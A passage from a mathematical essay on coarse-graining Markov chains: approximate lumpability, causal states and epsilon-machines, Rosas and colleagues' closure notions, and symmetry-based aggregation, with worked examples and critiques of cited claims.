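Andrieux's paper includes a purported proof that σ₂ is below 1 for every chain that can get from any state to any other in some fixed number of ticks, but the coin chain is a counterexample. It can reach every state in two ticks, but its σ₂ is exactly 1, so neither bound shrinks, even though the true discrepancy is zero from the second tick on. The bounds still hold, but they are useful only when σ₂ is clearly below 1.

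Even then, an error that shrinks to zero is weak evidence for a grouping. Once a chain's distribution no longer depends on its starting state, any reduced chain with the right long-run frequencies predicts it perfectly, even if the blocks make no sense.

### Nearly decomposable systems and the choice of time step

Some systems lose some information about their starting state quickly and other information slowly. One example is a person wandering between two rooms joined by a door, with four states: the far end of the first room (state 1), beside the door in the first room (state 2), beside the door in the second room (state 3) and the far end of the second room (state 4).

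| From / to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A chain like this, with frequent moves inside blocks and rare moves between them, is *nearly decomposable*. Sonnentag and colleagues trace the idea to a 1961 paper by Herbert Simon and Albert Ando, and note that Courtois later applied it to computer systems.

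Grouping the states by room is not exactly lumpable. At the next tick, the probability of being in the other room is 0 from state 1 and 0.02 from state 2, and the information gap is 0.010 bits. But within a few ticks, the person's position in the room is almost random, wherever they started. If we look only every 20 ticks, the probability of being in the other room is 0.157 from state 1 and 0.170 from state 2, and the gap is 0.00024 bits. A test with a threshold of 0.001 bits would reject the grouping at one tick and accept it at 20. The row difference changes much less, from 0.02 to 0.013, so a test based on it might give the same result at both intervals.

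The present room also still provides about 0.36 bits of information about the room 20 ticks later. Grouping the states as {1, 3} and {2, 4} instead mixes up the rooms. The largest row difference is the same as for the rooms, 0.02 at one tick and 0.013 at 20, but the present block provides almost no information about the next one, even after a single tick. At long time steps, near-decomposability makes many groupings almost closed, most of them because there is hardly anything left to predict. After several hundred ticks, even the starting room no longer helps predict the current one, and every grouping passes.

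Slower observation does not always favour a grouping, because the information the grouping loses can shrink in bits but grow as a share of what the exact state provides. In the three-state chain, the exact state provides 0.020 bits about the next block, and the present block provides 0.0135 bits. The gap of 0.006 bits is about 32% of the available information. With a time step of two ticks, the gap shrinks to 0.0014 bits but is 96% of the available information, so the grouping is nearly worthless for prediction. This is because {a, b} and {c} now lead to c with nearly equal probabilities, 0.30 and 0.31, while a and b still differ, at 0.27 and 0.32.

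Errors also need checking in nearly decomposable chains, where moves between blocks are rare. Sonnentag's bachelor's thesis, *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025), gives a nearly decomposable case that meets the general error bound with equality, so near-decomposability alone doesn't guarantee a better bound.

### How small is small enough?

No mathematical rule determines whether a gap of 0.006 bits is small. It is less than 1% of the uncertainty about the next block, but 32% of the part that knowing the exact state could remove. A researcher could honestly quote either figure. If the gap were estimated from finite data, its value would also be uncertain.

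A threshold can also let through a useless description. In the predator–prey model, which has 10,201 states, Michel and Siegle found a defect of 0.0092 for the partition that puts every state in one block. Their best result beyond that was a defect of 0.0057, with 9,972 groups. A threshold of 0.01 would therefore allow a description that retains nothing about the state, and tightening it to 0.006 would require one that retains nearly everything.

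Blöchl and colleagues guard against empty descriptions by minimising a weighted sum of the one-step information gap and the information about the present state that is lost when only the next block is visible. A parameter β between 0 and 1 sets the weights. At β = 0 only the gap counts, so a single block gets a perfect score unless the number of blocks is fixed in advance. At β = 1/2, minimising the sum amounts to finding the blocks that best predict their own next value. This is a sensible repair, but the user must still choose β.

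Allowing a tolerance causes another problem, which matters more for whether abstractions are unique. Partition refinement gives a single coarsest partition because equality of probabilities is transitive, but closeness is not. Suppose three states of a machine have chances of 10%, 15% and 20% of breaking down at the next tick and are otherwise alike. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, we can merge the first two or the last two, but not all three, and we have no reason to prefer one merger over the other. Michel and Siegle also note that, in general, there is no unique coarsest grouping under their own tolerance-based definition. Two learners with the same target, data and tolerance could therefore settle on different partitions.

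Sometimes the choice of threshold hardly matters. Michel and Siegle generated 100 chains with 200 states each, built from 20 groups and then slightly perturbed. With one of their algorithms, the defect dropped sharply at about 20 groups, so a wide range of thresholds would have recovered the original groups. A drop like this seems to me the most convincing kind of evidence for an approximate grouping, but whether it appears depends on the search algorithm as well as the system. The algorithm that did best on the standard models missed the 20 groups and needed about 120 to reach a similar defect.

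Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, use no threshold. In their framework, *state space compression*, the user specifies what to predict, how to score a prediction and how much each future time matters. For a flock of birds, the user might want to predict the position of the flock's centre rather than the position of every bird. The user then chooses a coarse description, a rule for how it changes and a way of reading the prediction off it. The best choice minimises the combined total of prediction error, the computation needed to run the reduced model and the measurement or calculation needed to set its starting state. The coarse description need not be a Markov chain, although Wolpert and colleagues expect that good ones will often be close to one.

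In the three-state chain, keeping a and b separate gains 0.006 bits per tick but requires one extra state. The full chain is better if that gain outweighs the extra state, and the two blocks are better otherwise. This choice depends on a weighting of bits against states instead of a threshold, and the transition matrix determines neither.

Once we fix the partition, the time step and the measure, the defect depends only on the system. Whether it is acceptable depends on what the observer wants to predict, how far ahead, and how limited memory and computation are. Two learners could understand a system equally well and still draw its blocks differently because one has more memory. But if one partition predicts the chosen observable better than another and also needs fewer resources to measure and run, it is the better choice however scarce those resources are.

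## Causal states: the smallest memory that predicts a process

Testing for lumpability requires a list of micro states, but often an observer has only a record of measurements and doesn't know what states produced it. In 1989 the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed building states from the record itself, by grouping histories that give the same probabilities for every possible future. They called these groups *causal states*. In the notebook *Prediction Processes* (2016), the statistician Cosma Shalizi counts at least six independent inventions of this scheme, in fields from the philosophy of science to machine learning.

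### Grouping histories by what they predict

Let u and v be two histories of observations, each stretching back indefinitely. They are equivalent, written u ~ v, if

Pr(future | u) = Pr(future | v)

for every possible future of any length. A causal state is a class of equivalent histories. The *epsilon-machine* of a process consists of its causal states and the transitions between them: the probability of each next symbol in each state, and the state that the symbol leads to.

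In the two-molecule box, this grouping discards information even when an observer sees the full arrangement at every tick. LL and RR have identical rows in the transition matrix, so they have identical futures, and the same is true of LR and RL. The process therefore has two causal states, one for an even number of molecules on the left and one for an odd number, each with probability 1/2. The entropy of the causal states is the *statistical complexity* of the process, the amount of information about the past that an ideal predictor has to keep. Here it is 1 bit, while the entropy of the arrangement is 2 bits.

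The definition compares whole futures because comparing only the next symbol would not be enough. In the repeating sequence 001001001, a 0 always follows a 1, and a 0 also follows the first 0 of each pair. If we merged these two situations, we could still predict the next symbol perfectly. But after that 0 arrived, an observer who remembered only the merged state could not tell whether a 0 or a 1 came next. The causal states keep the two situations separate because their futures differ at the second symbol.

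In general, the current causal state and the next symbol always fix the next causal state. Suppose that u ~ v and that the symbol a comes next. For any later event F,

Pr(F | ua) = Pr(a, then F | u) / Pr(a | u).

The numerator and denominator are both probabilities of futures after u, so they have the same values after v. Therefore ua ~ va. An observer can discard the history, keep only the state and update it as each symbol arrives. So the causal states form a Markov chain, even if the observations do not.

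### The Even process

In the Even process, 1s come in runs of even length between 0s. If the number of 1s since the last 0 is even (or there are none), the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the number is odd, the next symbol must be 1. Nothing else about the past matters, so there are two causal states:

| Causal state | Next symbol | Probability | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 1/2 | Even |
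| Even | 1 | 1/2 | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | 1 | Even |

The process enters the odd state only from the even state, and does so half the time. The odd state is therefore half as common, and the probabilities are 2/3 for even and 1/3 for odd. The statistical complexity is

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

The *entropy rate* is the average uncertainty about the next symbol that remains once the whole past is known. This uncertainty is 1 bit in the even state and zero in the odd state, so the entropy rate is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 ≈ 0.667 bits. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) gives the same two figures.

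No fixed-length window of past symbols can replace the two causal states of the Even process. A window that contains a 0 is enough, because the observer can count the 1s after it. But a window of ten 1s does not show whether the run began an even or an odd number of symbols ago. The best forecast from that window gives the next 0 a probability of 1/3, when the right figure is either 1/2 or 0. Longer windows make this situation rarer but never eliminate it. A window of ten symbols consists entirely of 1s about 3% of the time, and the average loss is about 0.008 bits per prediction. An observer who uses ten-symbol windows therefore has to distinguish 232 possible windows, and still predicts slightly less accurately than one who tracks the two causal states.

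Algorithms can find causal states from data. The algorithm in *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) recovered both states of the Even process, and their transitions, from a sample. It also found a temporary third state, the kind that describes an observer who has not yet seen enough to tell the other two apart.

### Optimal, smallest and unique

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that no way of grouping histories predicts better than causal states, and that no grouping that predicts equally well has lower entropy. They also proved that any grouping that matches the causal states in both prediction and entropy is the same grouping with different labels.

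Causal states predict the future as well as any summary of the history can, which follows almost directly from their definition. All the histories in a causal state share the same future probabilities, so knowing the state is as useful for prediction as knowing the history, and no summary can contain more information than the history itself.

No grouping of histories can predict as well as the causal states with less memory. If a grouping puts histories from two causal states into one class, its forecast for that class is a weighted average of two different forecasts, and the entropy of that average is always higher than the weighted average of their entropies. In the Even process, merging the two states raises the uncertainty about the next symbol from 0.667 bits to 0.918. A grouping that predicts perfectly can therefore split causal states but cannot mix them, except for histories with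 a total probability of zero. Its state R then determines the causal state S, so R has at least as much entropy as S.

Uniqueness follows from the identity H(R) = H(S) + H(R|S), which holds because R determines S. If R and S have the same finite entropy, then H(R|S) = 0, so S also determines R and the two groupings coincide. This proof subtracts H(S) from H(R), so it fails when the statistical complexity is infinite. Shalizi avoids the problem in his notebook by defining a grouping as minimal if every equally predictive grouping determines it. Any two minimal groupings then determine each other, whatever their entropies.

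Partition refinement also gave a unique answer, but only after someone had chosen what to predict. With causal states, the target is the entire future of the observations, so choosing the observations also determines what to predict.

Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorems also assume a stationary process with discrete values and discrete time steps, no spatial extent, and exactly known probabilities for sequences of every length. Some of these conditions are only for convenience. According to Shalizi's notebook, the probabilist Frank Knight had covered continuous time and non-stationary processes by 1975. The assumption of exact probabilities is harder to relax. With finite data, an observer can only judge whether two histories have *similar* futures, and then, as in approximate lumping, the best grouping of histories need not be unique.

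Shalizi and Crutchfield also assume that the observer predicts only from the past of the process and cares about futures of every length. For an observer who needs only the next L symbols, *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* shows that "truncated" causal states, built from futures of that length, are the smallest optimal states. The repeating sequence 001001001... has three full causal states but only two truncated ones for L = 1. However, an observer who remembers only the current truncated state cannot always determine the next one from the new symbol.

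### What "causal" means when part of the system is hidden

Shalizi and Crutchfield say that they use "causal" in the weakest sense, in which one kind of event follows another with a regular probability. Their definition concerns passive observation. For someone who records the weather and a barometer, a falling needle and a steady one put the record in different causal states because the chance of a storm differs between them, even though pushing the needle down by hand would not bring a storm.

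Causal states can also miss real causes. The blocks of the coin chain look like fair tosses, so they have a single causal state and a statistical complexity of zero, even though the micro state determines the next block.

Shalizi argues in his notebook that causal states still reveal something about interventions. Causal states mark out regions of micro states, and he suggests that a change within one region may affect other things but not the distribution of observations. The coin chain is a counterexample. All four of its micro states lie in one region, but moving the system from state 1 to state 2 changes the next block from A to B. The claim is safer if limited to micro states in their natural proportions. To find what the record leaves out, we have to group the micro histories by the macro futures they predict, as the upsilon-machine does.

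### The same motion with different labels

*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) describes the Golden Mean process, which moves between two states with the same probabilities as the Even process. The step from the first state to the second produces a 0, and the other two steps produce a 1. The last symbol therefore reveals the state, so a window of one symbol is enough, whereas no finite window is enough for the Even process. Both processes have a statistical complexity of 0.918 bits.

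Changing what we measure can also change the number of causal states. If an observer of the two-molecule box sees only the first molecule, the record is a series of fair coin tosses, because that molecule crosses with probability 1/2 at every tick. Its epsilon-machine has one state and no memory, whereas the machine for the full arrangement has two states and 1 bit. Barnett and Crutchfield point out that any model built from measurements describes the system and the sensor together. The uniqueness theorem therefore applies once the sensor is fixed, and two learners with different sensors can have different causal states, each uniquely best for its own sensor.

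### Beliefs and infinite sets of states

In all these examples, an observer can eventually work out from the symbols which state the process is in. That isn't true of a source with two hidden states, A and B, that follows these rules. From A, the source produces a 0 and then either stays in A or moves to B, with equal probability. From B, it either produces a 0 and stays or produces a 1 and returns to A, with equal probability.

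After a 1, the source is in A, but after the next 0 it could be in either state. The observer's *belief state* is the probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. (Experiments have found the geometry of such beliefs inside transformers.) If the current probability of B is b, observing another 0 changes it to 1/(2 − b). This probability is 0 just after a 1, then becomes 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, reaching n/(n + 1) after n zeros. The chance that the next symbol is 1 is half of this, which differs for every n, so each n is a separate causal state.

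A source with two equally common hidden states, and so 1 bit of memory, therefore has infinitely many causal states. Barnett and Crutchfield put the entropy of these causal states at about 2.71 bits, which is finite because long runs of 0s are rare. In the theorem, "smallest" means smallest among predictive models whose state is a function of the history. The two-state model is smaller, but its state is not a function of the history, so an observer who uses it must keep track of a probability for each hidden state, and those probabilities are the causal states.

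*Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017) reports that most processes need infinitely many causal states, usually uncountably many. When a symbol does not determine the next hidden state, each observation can move the belief about the hidden state to a new point. These points often form a fractal.

A learner with limited memory then has to merge some causal states and accept worse predictions. Marzen and Crutchfield divide the space of beliefs into boxes with sides of length ε and treat each occupied box as one feature. Nearby beliefs give similar forecasts, so the lost predictive information d shrinks at least in proportion to ε. The number of occupied boxes grows as (1/ε)^D, where D is the fractal dimension of the set of beliefs. The number of features needed therefore grows no faster than

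(1/d)^D.

The estimated values of D for three example processes, each with three hidden states, were about 0.3, 1.8 and 1.9. When D is 1.8 and the loss is already small, halving the loss takes at most about 3.5 times as many features.

Windows of past symbols follow a similar law with a different exponent, h/λ, where h is the rate at which the number of possible windows grows and λ is the rate at which the loss shrinks as the windows get longer. For the Even process, halving the loss takes two more symbols, and so about 2.6 times as many windows. Since λ can be arbitrarily small, h/λ has no upper limit, whereas D can never exceed the number of hidden states. Marzen and Crutchfield expect belief boxes to do better in many situations, but note exceptions.

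Some infinite machines are easy to approximate. In the source with states A and B, an observer could merge all runs of ten or more 0s and keep just 11 features. Such runs are in progress 0.6% of the time, and within them the true chance of a 1 varies only between 0.45 and 0.5. Marzen and Crutchfield argue that for this source the loss falls roughly exponentially with the number of features, and that the number of states a researcher can justify should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Simulation results were consistent with this, although the search covered only a family of machines chosen to suit the source.

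If two learners with different amounts of memory both use belief boxes, they approximate the same set of beliefs, one more finely than the other.

### Input and output: learners that act

An epsilon-machine describes a process that an observer only watches. For a system that responds to inputs, Barnett and Crutchfield define the *epsilon-transducer*. Its states group together histories of inputs and outputs that give the same probabilities for future outputs under every possible sequence of future inputs. The states predict how the system will respond to inputs, but do not predict the inputs themselves. Barnett and Crutchfield prove that these states are also optimal, minimal and unique, provided that outputs do not depend on later inputs.

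One of their examples is a device that outputs 1 when the current and previous inputs are both 0, and 0 otherwise. It has two causal states, because its response depends on the previous input. If the inputs are fair coin tosses, both states are equally common and the statistical complexity is 1 bit. If every input is 1, the device stays in one state and the statistical complexity is zero.

This matters for a learner that chooses the inputs. If it always sends a 1, it always gets a 0 back, so it has no evidence of the transducer's second state, and a one-state model fits everything it will ever see. A learner that tries both inputs on the same transducer needs a two-state model.

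A learner may also need to remember its own actions. Another of Barnett and Crutchfield's devices copies its input when the number of 1s received since the last 0 is even, and flips it when the number is odd. No fixed-length window of past inputs alone, or of past outputs alone, is always enough to predict what the device will do to the next input. The last input and output together are enough, because comparing them shows whether the device just copied or flipped.

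Barnett and Crutchfield suggest describing an agent and its environment as two transducers, each taking the other's output as its input. They offer this as a direction for research and do not work out an example.

### Are thermodynamic macrostates causal states?

Physicists disagree about whether a macrostate, such as a gas's pressure and temperature, is a fact about the gas or reflects what people can measure. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore (2003) argue that it is both. People choose which quantities to observe. If the current values of those quantities don't predict their future values, investigators look for further variables until they can make the prediction without using past values. Shalizi and Moore propose that good macrostates are the descriptions at which this search ends, and that these are the causal states of the quantities first chosen.

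Pressure, volume and temperature already pass this test for an ideal gas near equilibrium. The applied field alone fails it for a magnet, whose response also depends on which fields were applied before. Adding the current magnetisation to the description removes the need for that history. Other descriptions contain too much detail. The rod-shaped molecules of some liquid crystals are the same at both ends, so if an instrument assigns them a direction as well as an axis, the causal states merge the two opposite directions because the difference between them has no consequences.

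Shalizi and Moore also compare how efficiently different descriptions of a system predict their own futures. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of atoms, the fluctuating energy has an entropy of 33.3 bits. With a time step of one millisecond, 28.9 of those bits, or 87%, help to predict its future. For the complete microscopic state, the share is only about 50%, even with a time step of one nanosecond. They propose that a coarse description *emerges* from a finer one if it has a higher share. But a high share does not make a description informative. A description that records only whether the count in the two-molecule box is odd or even has a share of 100%, because the count alternates between the two.

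In their argument, Shalizi and Moore treat each causal state as a region of microscopic states, which some instrument could in principle detect. This works if the microscopic dynamics are deterministic and reversible, as in classical mechanics, because the present state then fixes the whole past record. But they also allow random dynamics, where it can fail. For example, the source with hidden states A and B has infinitely many causal states, and two hidden states cannot be divided into infinitely many regions. Its causal states describe what an observer has reason to believe, so an instrument that examined only the source's present state could not detect them.

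Even where the argument holds, different observables give different macrostates. Thermodynamics describes a fluid by bulk quantities and hydrodynamics by local densities, and Shalizi and Moore accept both as answers to different questions, writing that "Nature has no preferred questions." They admit that they cannot explain why temperature is a good variable for almost every system, including systems with very different microscopic physics. Anyone who hopes that different learners will find the same abstractions needs such an explanation. The uniqueness theorem does not provide one, because it applies only after the observables have been chosen.

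## Informational, causal and computational closure

Causal states are computed from a record, so they can't show whether the record omits something that matters. Lumpability compares a description with the full system, but it also requires the blocks to form a Markov chain, and a description can be self-contained without doing so. In 2024, Rosas and colleagues combined the two ideas by grouping past histories twice, once using the micro record and once using only the macro record, and checking whether the groupings match. Their results assume discrete values, discrete time steps and a stationary process.

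### Three machines

A micro process X and a feature Z_t = f(X_t) have three machines between them. The machines differ in whose past they group and whose future they predict:

| Machine | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-machine of X | micro | micro |
| Epsilon-machine of Z | macro | macro |
| Upsilon-machine of Z | micro | macro |

Two micro histories share a state of the *upsilon-machine* if they give the same probabilities for every possible macro future. These states are the smallest memory that lets an observer who sees the whole system predict the feature as well as possible. The proof is the same as for causal states.

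The machines can differ even for a simple system. For the blocks of the coin chain, the epsilon-machine has one state, but the upsilon-machine has two because A always follows micro states 1 and 3 and B always follows 2 and 4.

### Three kinds of closure

A feature is *informationally closed* if the micro past adds nothing to the macro past when we predict the macro future, however far ahead:

I(X past; Z future | Z past) = 0.

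The quantity on the left is the *closure gap*. The macro past is a function of the micro past, so the gap is also a difference,

I(X past; Z future) − I(Z past; Z future).

The first term is the information the upsilon-machine's state gives about the macro future, and the second is the information the feature's own causal state gives about it. For the coin chain the gap is 1 bit, because the micro state determines the next block and gives no information about later ones. The one-step gap used for approximate lumpability ignores the feature's earlier values, so it can be positive when the closure gap is zero.

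A feature is *causally closed* if its upsilon-machine and its epsilon-machine are the same grouping with different labels. Every difference in the micro past that matters to the feature's future is then reflected in the feature's own past. Rosas and colleagues take this to mean that someone who wants to control the feature gains nothing by setting micro details. They add that this holds only if X describes the whole system and interventions don't change its transition probabilities. Otherwise "causal" has only the weak, predictive sense it has in "causal state".

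A feature is *computationally closed* if its causal states are a function of the causal states of X. Merging states in the epsilon-machine of X then gives the feature's epsilon-machine, without going back to the data. For example, if X consists of two independent machines running side by side, each one is computationally closed.

### How the three are related

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure, which compares two amounts of information, is equivalent to causal closure, which requires two groupings to coincide. If the groupings coincide, they give the same information and the gap between the two amounts is zero. For the converse, let E′ be the feature's causal state and U the state of its upsilon-machine, and suppose the gap is zero. E′ then predicts the macro future as well as the whole micro past does. U is the coarsest grouping of micro histories that predicts this well,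 so E′ determines U. This makes U a grouping of *macro* histories too, and E′ is the coarsest of those that predict optimally, so U also determines E′ and the two groupings coincide. A researcher can therefore test for causal closure by estimating the gap, without reconstructing either machine.

For features of the current state, informational closure also implies computational closure. The probability of a macro future is the sum of the probabilities of the micro futures that f maps to it. Two micro histories in the same causal state of X give every micro future the same probability, so they also give every macro future the same probability and share a state of the upsilon-machine. The causal state of X therefore determines U. If the feature is informationally closed, U and E′ are the same, so the causal state of X also determines E′.

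This can fail if the feature also depends on earlier states. Let X be a series of fair coin tosses and let the feature report the last two tosses. The macro record contains every toss, so the gap is zero. But an observer of the feature has to remember the latest toss, which will appear again in the next pair, whereas X has only one causal state, and no function of a single state takes two values. (Rosas and colleagues use a different example, a feature that reports the micro state one tick late. That feature is not informationally closed unless the system is deterministic, because the micro record already contains the value that the feature will report next.)

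Computational closure does not imply informational or causal closure. The coin chain's blocks have a single causal state, which is a function of anything, so they are computationally closed. But their gap is 1 bit, so they are not self-contained.

Closure is related to lumpability through the epsilon-machine of X, whose states form a Markov chain even when X does not. Given a closed feature, we can group the causal states of X by the E′ that each one determines. The present E′ and the feature's next value together determine the next E′. Because the feature is closed, the probabilities for that next value depend on the causal state of X only through E′. All the causal states in a group therefore have the same probability of moving to each group, which is the Kemeny–Snell condition. So every closed feature of the current state yields a strongly lumpable partition of the epsilon-machine. Conversely,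 the current block of any strongly lumpable partition is always a closed description, although it may depend on the history as well as on the current micro state.

Rosas and colleagues prove both directions for irreducible, aperiodic epsilon-machines. They need these assumptions because they use Geiger and Temmel's entropy test, though they say it is unclear whether the test requires aperiodicity. The argument above seems to need only that every causal state has positive probability.

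Computational closure similarly corresponds to weak lumpability. Causal states always form a Markov chain, so if E′ is a function of the causal state of X, grouping the causal states by E′ also produces one. Like weak lumpability, computational closure may not hold after a small disturbance, whereas informational closure does.

Only the partition on the epsilon-machine has to be lumpable, and it may differ from the feature's own blocks. For example, suppose a system cycles through four states, a, b, c and d, and the feature is A for the first two and B for the others. The chain is not lumpable with these blocks, since a leads to A and b leads to B. But two successive blocks determine the exact state, so the gap is zero. Rosas and colleagues prove that if a closed feature of a stationary, irreducible and aperiodic chain is itself Markov, the chain must be strongly lumpable.

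A longer memory does not guarantee closure either. In another of their four-state chains, the last two blocks predict the next one as well as the full macro history does, but knowing the micro state still adds 0.18 bits of information about the next block.

### A coarse description that needs more memory

Discarding detail would seem to make a system simpler to keep track of. Rosas and colleagues describe a kind of three-state chain for which it does the opposite. Here is a case with numbers:

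| From / to | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

States a and b have identical rows, so X has only two causal states, {a, b} and {c}. The two are equally common in the long run, so an ideal predictor of the full system needs 1 bit of memory.

Now let the feature be A when the system is in a, and B when it is in b or c. Straight after an A, the chance of another A is 0.5. After one B, the system is in b with probability 0.6 and in c with probability 0.4, so the chance of an A next is 0.38. Every further B makes c more likely, because the system often stays in c and can never go from c to b. The chance of an A falls to 0.287 after two Bs and 0.237 after three, and keeps falling towards 0.2 without reaching it. Each number of Bs since the last A gives a different forecast, so each is a separate causal state, and there are infinitely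 many.

The entropy of these causal states is about 3.2 bits. An observer who sees only A and B therefore needs about three times as much memory as one who sees everything, and still predicts the next value slightly worse, by about 0.02 bits per tick. The upsilon-machine has only two states, {a, b} and {c}. The observer who sees only A and B uses all the extra memory to guess, from the length of the run, which of these two states the system is in.

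This can't happen with a closed feature of the current state. The feature's causal states are a function of X's, so they can't have higher entropy. Memory is one reason a learner might do better with closed features, but it doesn't determine which one to use.

### Parity and stored patterns

A quantity that never changes is always closed, because its present value predicts its future perfectly. Rosas and colleagues illustrate this with cellular automata. Imagine a ring of n cells, each holding 0 or 1, which all update at once. Under rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if the sum of its own value and its two neighbours' values is odd, and 0 if the sum is even. Each old cell enters into three such sums, and three times a number is odd exactly when the number is odd. Whether the total number of 1s is odd or even, its *parity*, therefore never changes. If every starting arrangement is equally likely,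 the parity is odd or even with equal probability, and an observer has to remember 1 bit to predict it. (Rosas and colleagues treat the equal distribution as stationary, which is true only when n is not a multiple of 3, but the parity is conserved for any n.)

Rule 60 adds each cell to only one neighbour. Each old cell therefore appears in two sums, so the parity is even after the first tick, whatever it was before. Parity is closed here too, but only because it is always even from then on.

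Their most interesting example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of associative memory. It has n neurons, each in state +1 or −1, and stores m patterns p¹, ..., pᵐ. From a suitable start, the network tends to settle into a stored pattern that resembles its starting state. The connection between neurons i and j has the weight

w_ij = (1/n) Σ_μ p_i^μ p_j^μ,

where μ runs over the patterns. Each neuron receives the sum of all the neurons' states, multiplied by these weights, and this input fixes the probability that the neuron will be +1 at the next tick.

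The macro description is a list of *overlaps*, one for each pattern:

Z^μ = (1/n) Σ_i p_i^μ X_i.

An overlap is 1 if the network's state matches the pattern perfectly and −1 if it is the exact opposite. If we put the formula for the weights into the input and rearrange, we get

input to neuron j = Σ_μ p_j^μ Z^μ.

The overlaps therefore determine every neuron's probabilities for the next tick, and so the probabilities of the next overlaps. Once the overlaps are known, also knowing which of the 2ⁿ possible states the network is in doesn't change these probabilities. A network with 400 neurons and 24 patterns thus has a closed description in 24 numbers.

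The overlaps are closed because the weights are constructed so that neurons affect one another only through m sums, which are the overlaps. In a network with arbitrary weights, there is no reason to expect the overlaps with a chosen set of patterns to be closed.

### Symmetry as a source of closure

The count of molecules in the Ehrenfest model is closed because the molecules are interchangeable. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) turned this into a general method for finding closed features. A symmetry of a Markov chain is a relabelling of its states that leaves every transition probability unchanged. The method puts two states in the same block if some symmetry maps one to the other. If a symmetry maps x to x′, it also maps each move from x to an equally likely move from x′, and it keeps every state in its block. The probability of moving to any given block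 is therefore the same from x as from x′, so the partition is strongly lumpable.

A system with many symmetries has a hierarchy of closed descriptions, because using fewer of the symmetries gives smaller blocks. The selected symmetries must form a *group*, so combining or undoing them never leads outside the selection. In the Ehrenfest model, allowing all permutations of the molecules gives the overall count. If we paint half the molecules red and allow only permutations that preserve colour, we get separate counts of red and unpainted molecules.

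Symmetry is sufficient for closure but not necessary, as Rosas notes. In the exactly lumpable chain with blocks {a, b} and {c}, the blocks are closed even though swapping a and b is not a symmetry, because the system is likelier to stay at b than at a. The same paper also contains a theorem that the blocks are closed if and only if a certain average of the transition probabilities is unchanged by the group. But for any partition, one can construct a group that produces it, so this theorem mostly restates closure in other terms, and the useful result is that symmetry implies closure.

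Rosas tested the method on a Hopfield network of 400 neurons that stored the letters G, J and R, each in eight orientations, so rotating or reflecting the whole grid of neurons is a symmetry. Some of the resulting features record only which letter the network's state resembles, and others also record whether the letter is reflected. These features predicted their own values 250 ticks later substantially better than random groupings with the same number of values did. This is a weak test, because random groupings are easy to beat. It also doesn't establish closure, because a feature that predicts itself well can still have a gap. Closure doesn't require good self-prediction either, since a closed feature can be pure noise.

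The paper also derives the overlaps from symmetry, using permutations of neurons that leave every overlap unchanged, but this derivation isn't exact. With two patterns there are four kinds of neuron, according to whether each pattern has +1 or −1 at that position. The permutations preserve the number of active neurons of each kind, which gives four numbers, but there are only two overlaps. Rosas also sets each neuron's weight on itself to zero, so its input depends slightly on its own state as well as on the overlaps. As a result, with three or more patterns the overlaps are not, in general, exactly closed. The direct calculation from 2024 keeps the self-weights and so avoids this problem.

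Symmetry can also help an observer who has only noisy measurements. For 40 Ehrenfest molecules, a full belief state has about 1.1 trillion probabilities, one for each arrangement. If a noisy sensor reports the position of each molecule, the observer can instead add up the reports and keep 41 probabilities, one for each possible count. Rosas proves that the totals are enough to update these 41 probabilities exactly, and estimates that one update of the full belief state would take a supercomputer about 14 days. That estimate seems far too high, because it allows for moves between every pair of arrangements, when each arrangement can lead to at most 41. Storing a trillion probabilities is still a serious obstacle. Adding up the reports does lose some of their information about the count.

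### The energy of a magnet

Rosas and colleagues also present energy as a closed feature of the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet made of spins that point up or down. At each tick, a randomly chosen spin flips with a probability that is higher the more the flip would lower the energy. Their argument depends on the energy staying the same when the spins are permuted. This is true if every spin interacts equally with every other spin, as in the example they give in a note. But they state the conclusion for the Ising model in general, and in its best-known form each spin interacts only with its nearest neighbours.

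A ring of eight spins is enough to test the broader claim. Suppose that neighbouring spins have a lower energy when they point the same way, and that there is no external field. The energy then depends only on how many neighbouring pairs disagree. If four adjacent spins point up and the other four point down, two pairs disagree. The same is true if one spin points up and seven point down, so these arrangements have equal energy. But they differ in what the eight possible flips would do:

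| Arrangement | Flips that lower the energy | Flips that keep it the same | Flips that raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 up, 4 down | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 up, 7 down | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The energy can't fall at the next tick from the first arrangement, but it falls from the second with a probability between 1/16 and 1/8, depending on the temperature. Including past energies doesn't fix this, because the same energy record can end in either arrangement: a single up spin can grow into a row of four through flips that leave the energy unchanged. The energy is therefore not closed on this ring.

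The ring has less symmetry than a fully connected network. *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries* (2018) explains that a fully connected network allows all permutations, while a ring allows only rotations and reflections. If we also allow reversing all the spins at once, the 256 arrangements of the eight spins fall into 18 classes. Those classes are closed, but the energy takes only five values, so it merges many of them.

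Banisch and Lima (2012), in *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks*, found the same dependence on the network in the voter model, where people hold one of two opinions and copy one another at random. The number of people with each opinion is closed if all pairs interact equally often. With three people, removing the link between the second and third breaks this closure. If the first person is the only dissenter, either of the others can change that person's mind, but if the second or third person is the only dissenter, only the first can. A closed description therefore also has to record whether the dissenter is the first person.

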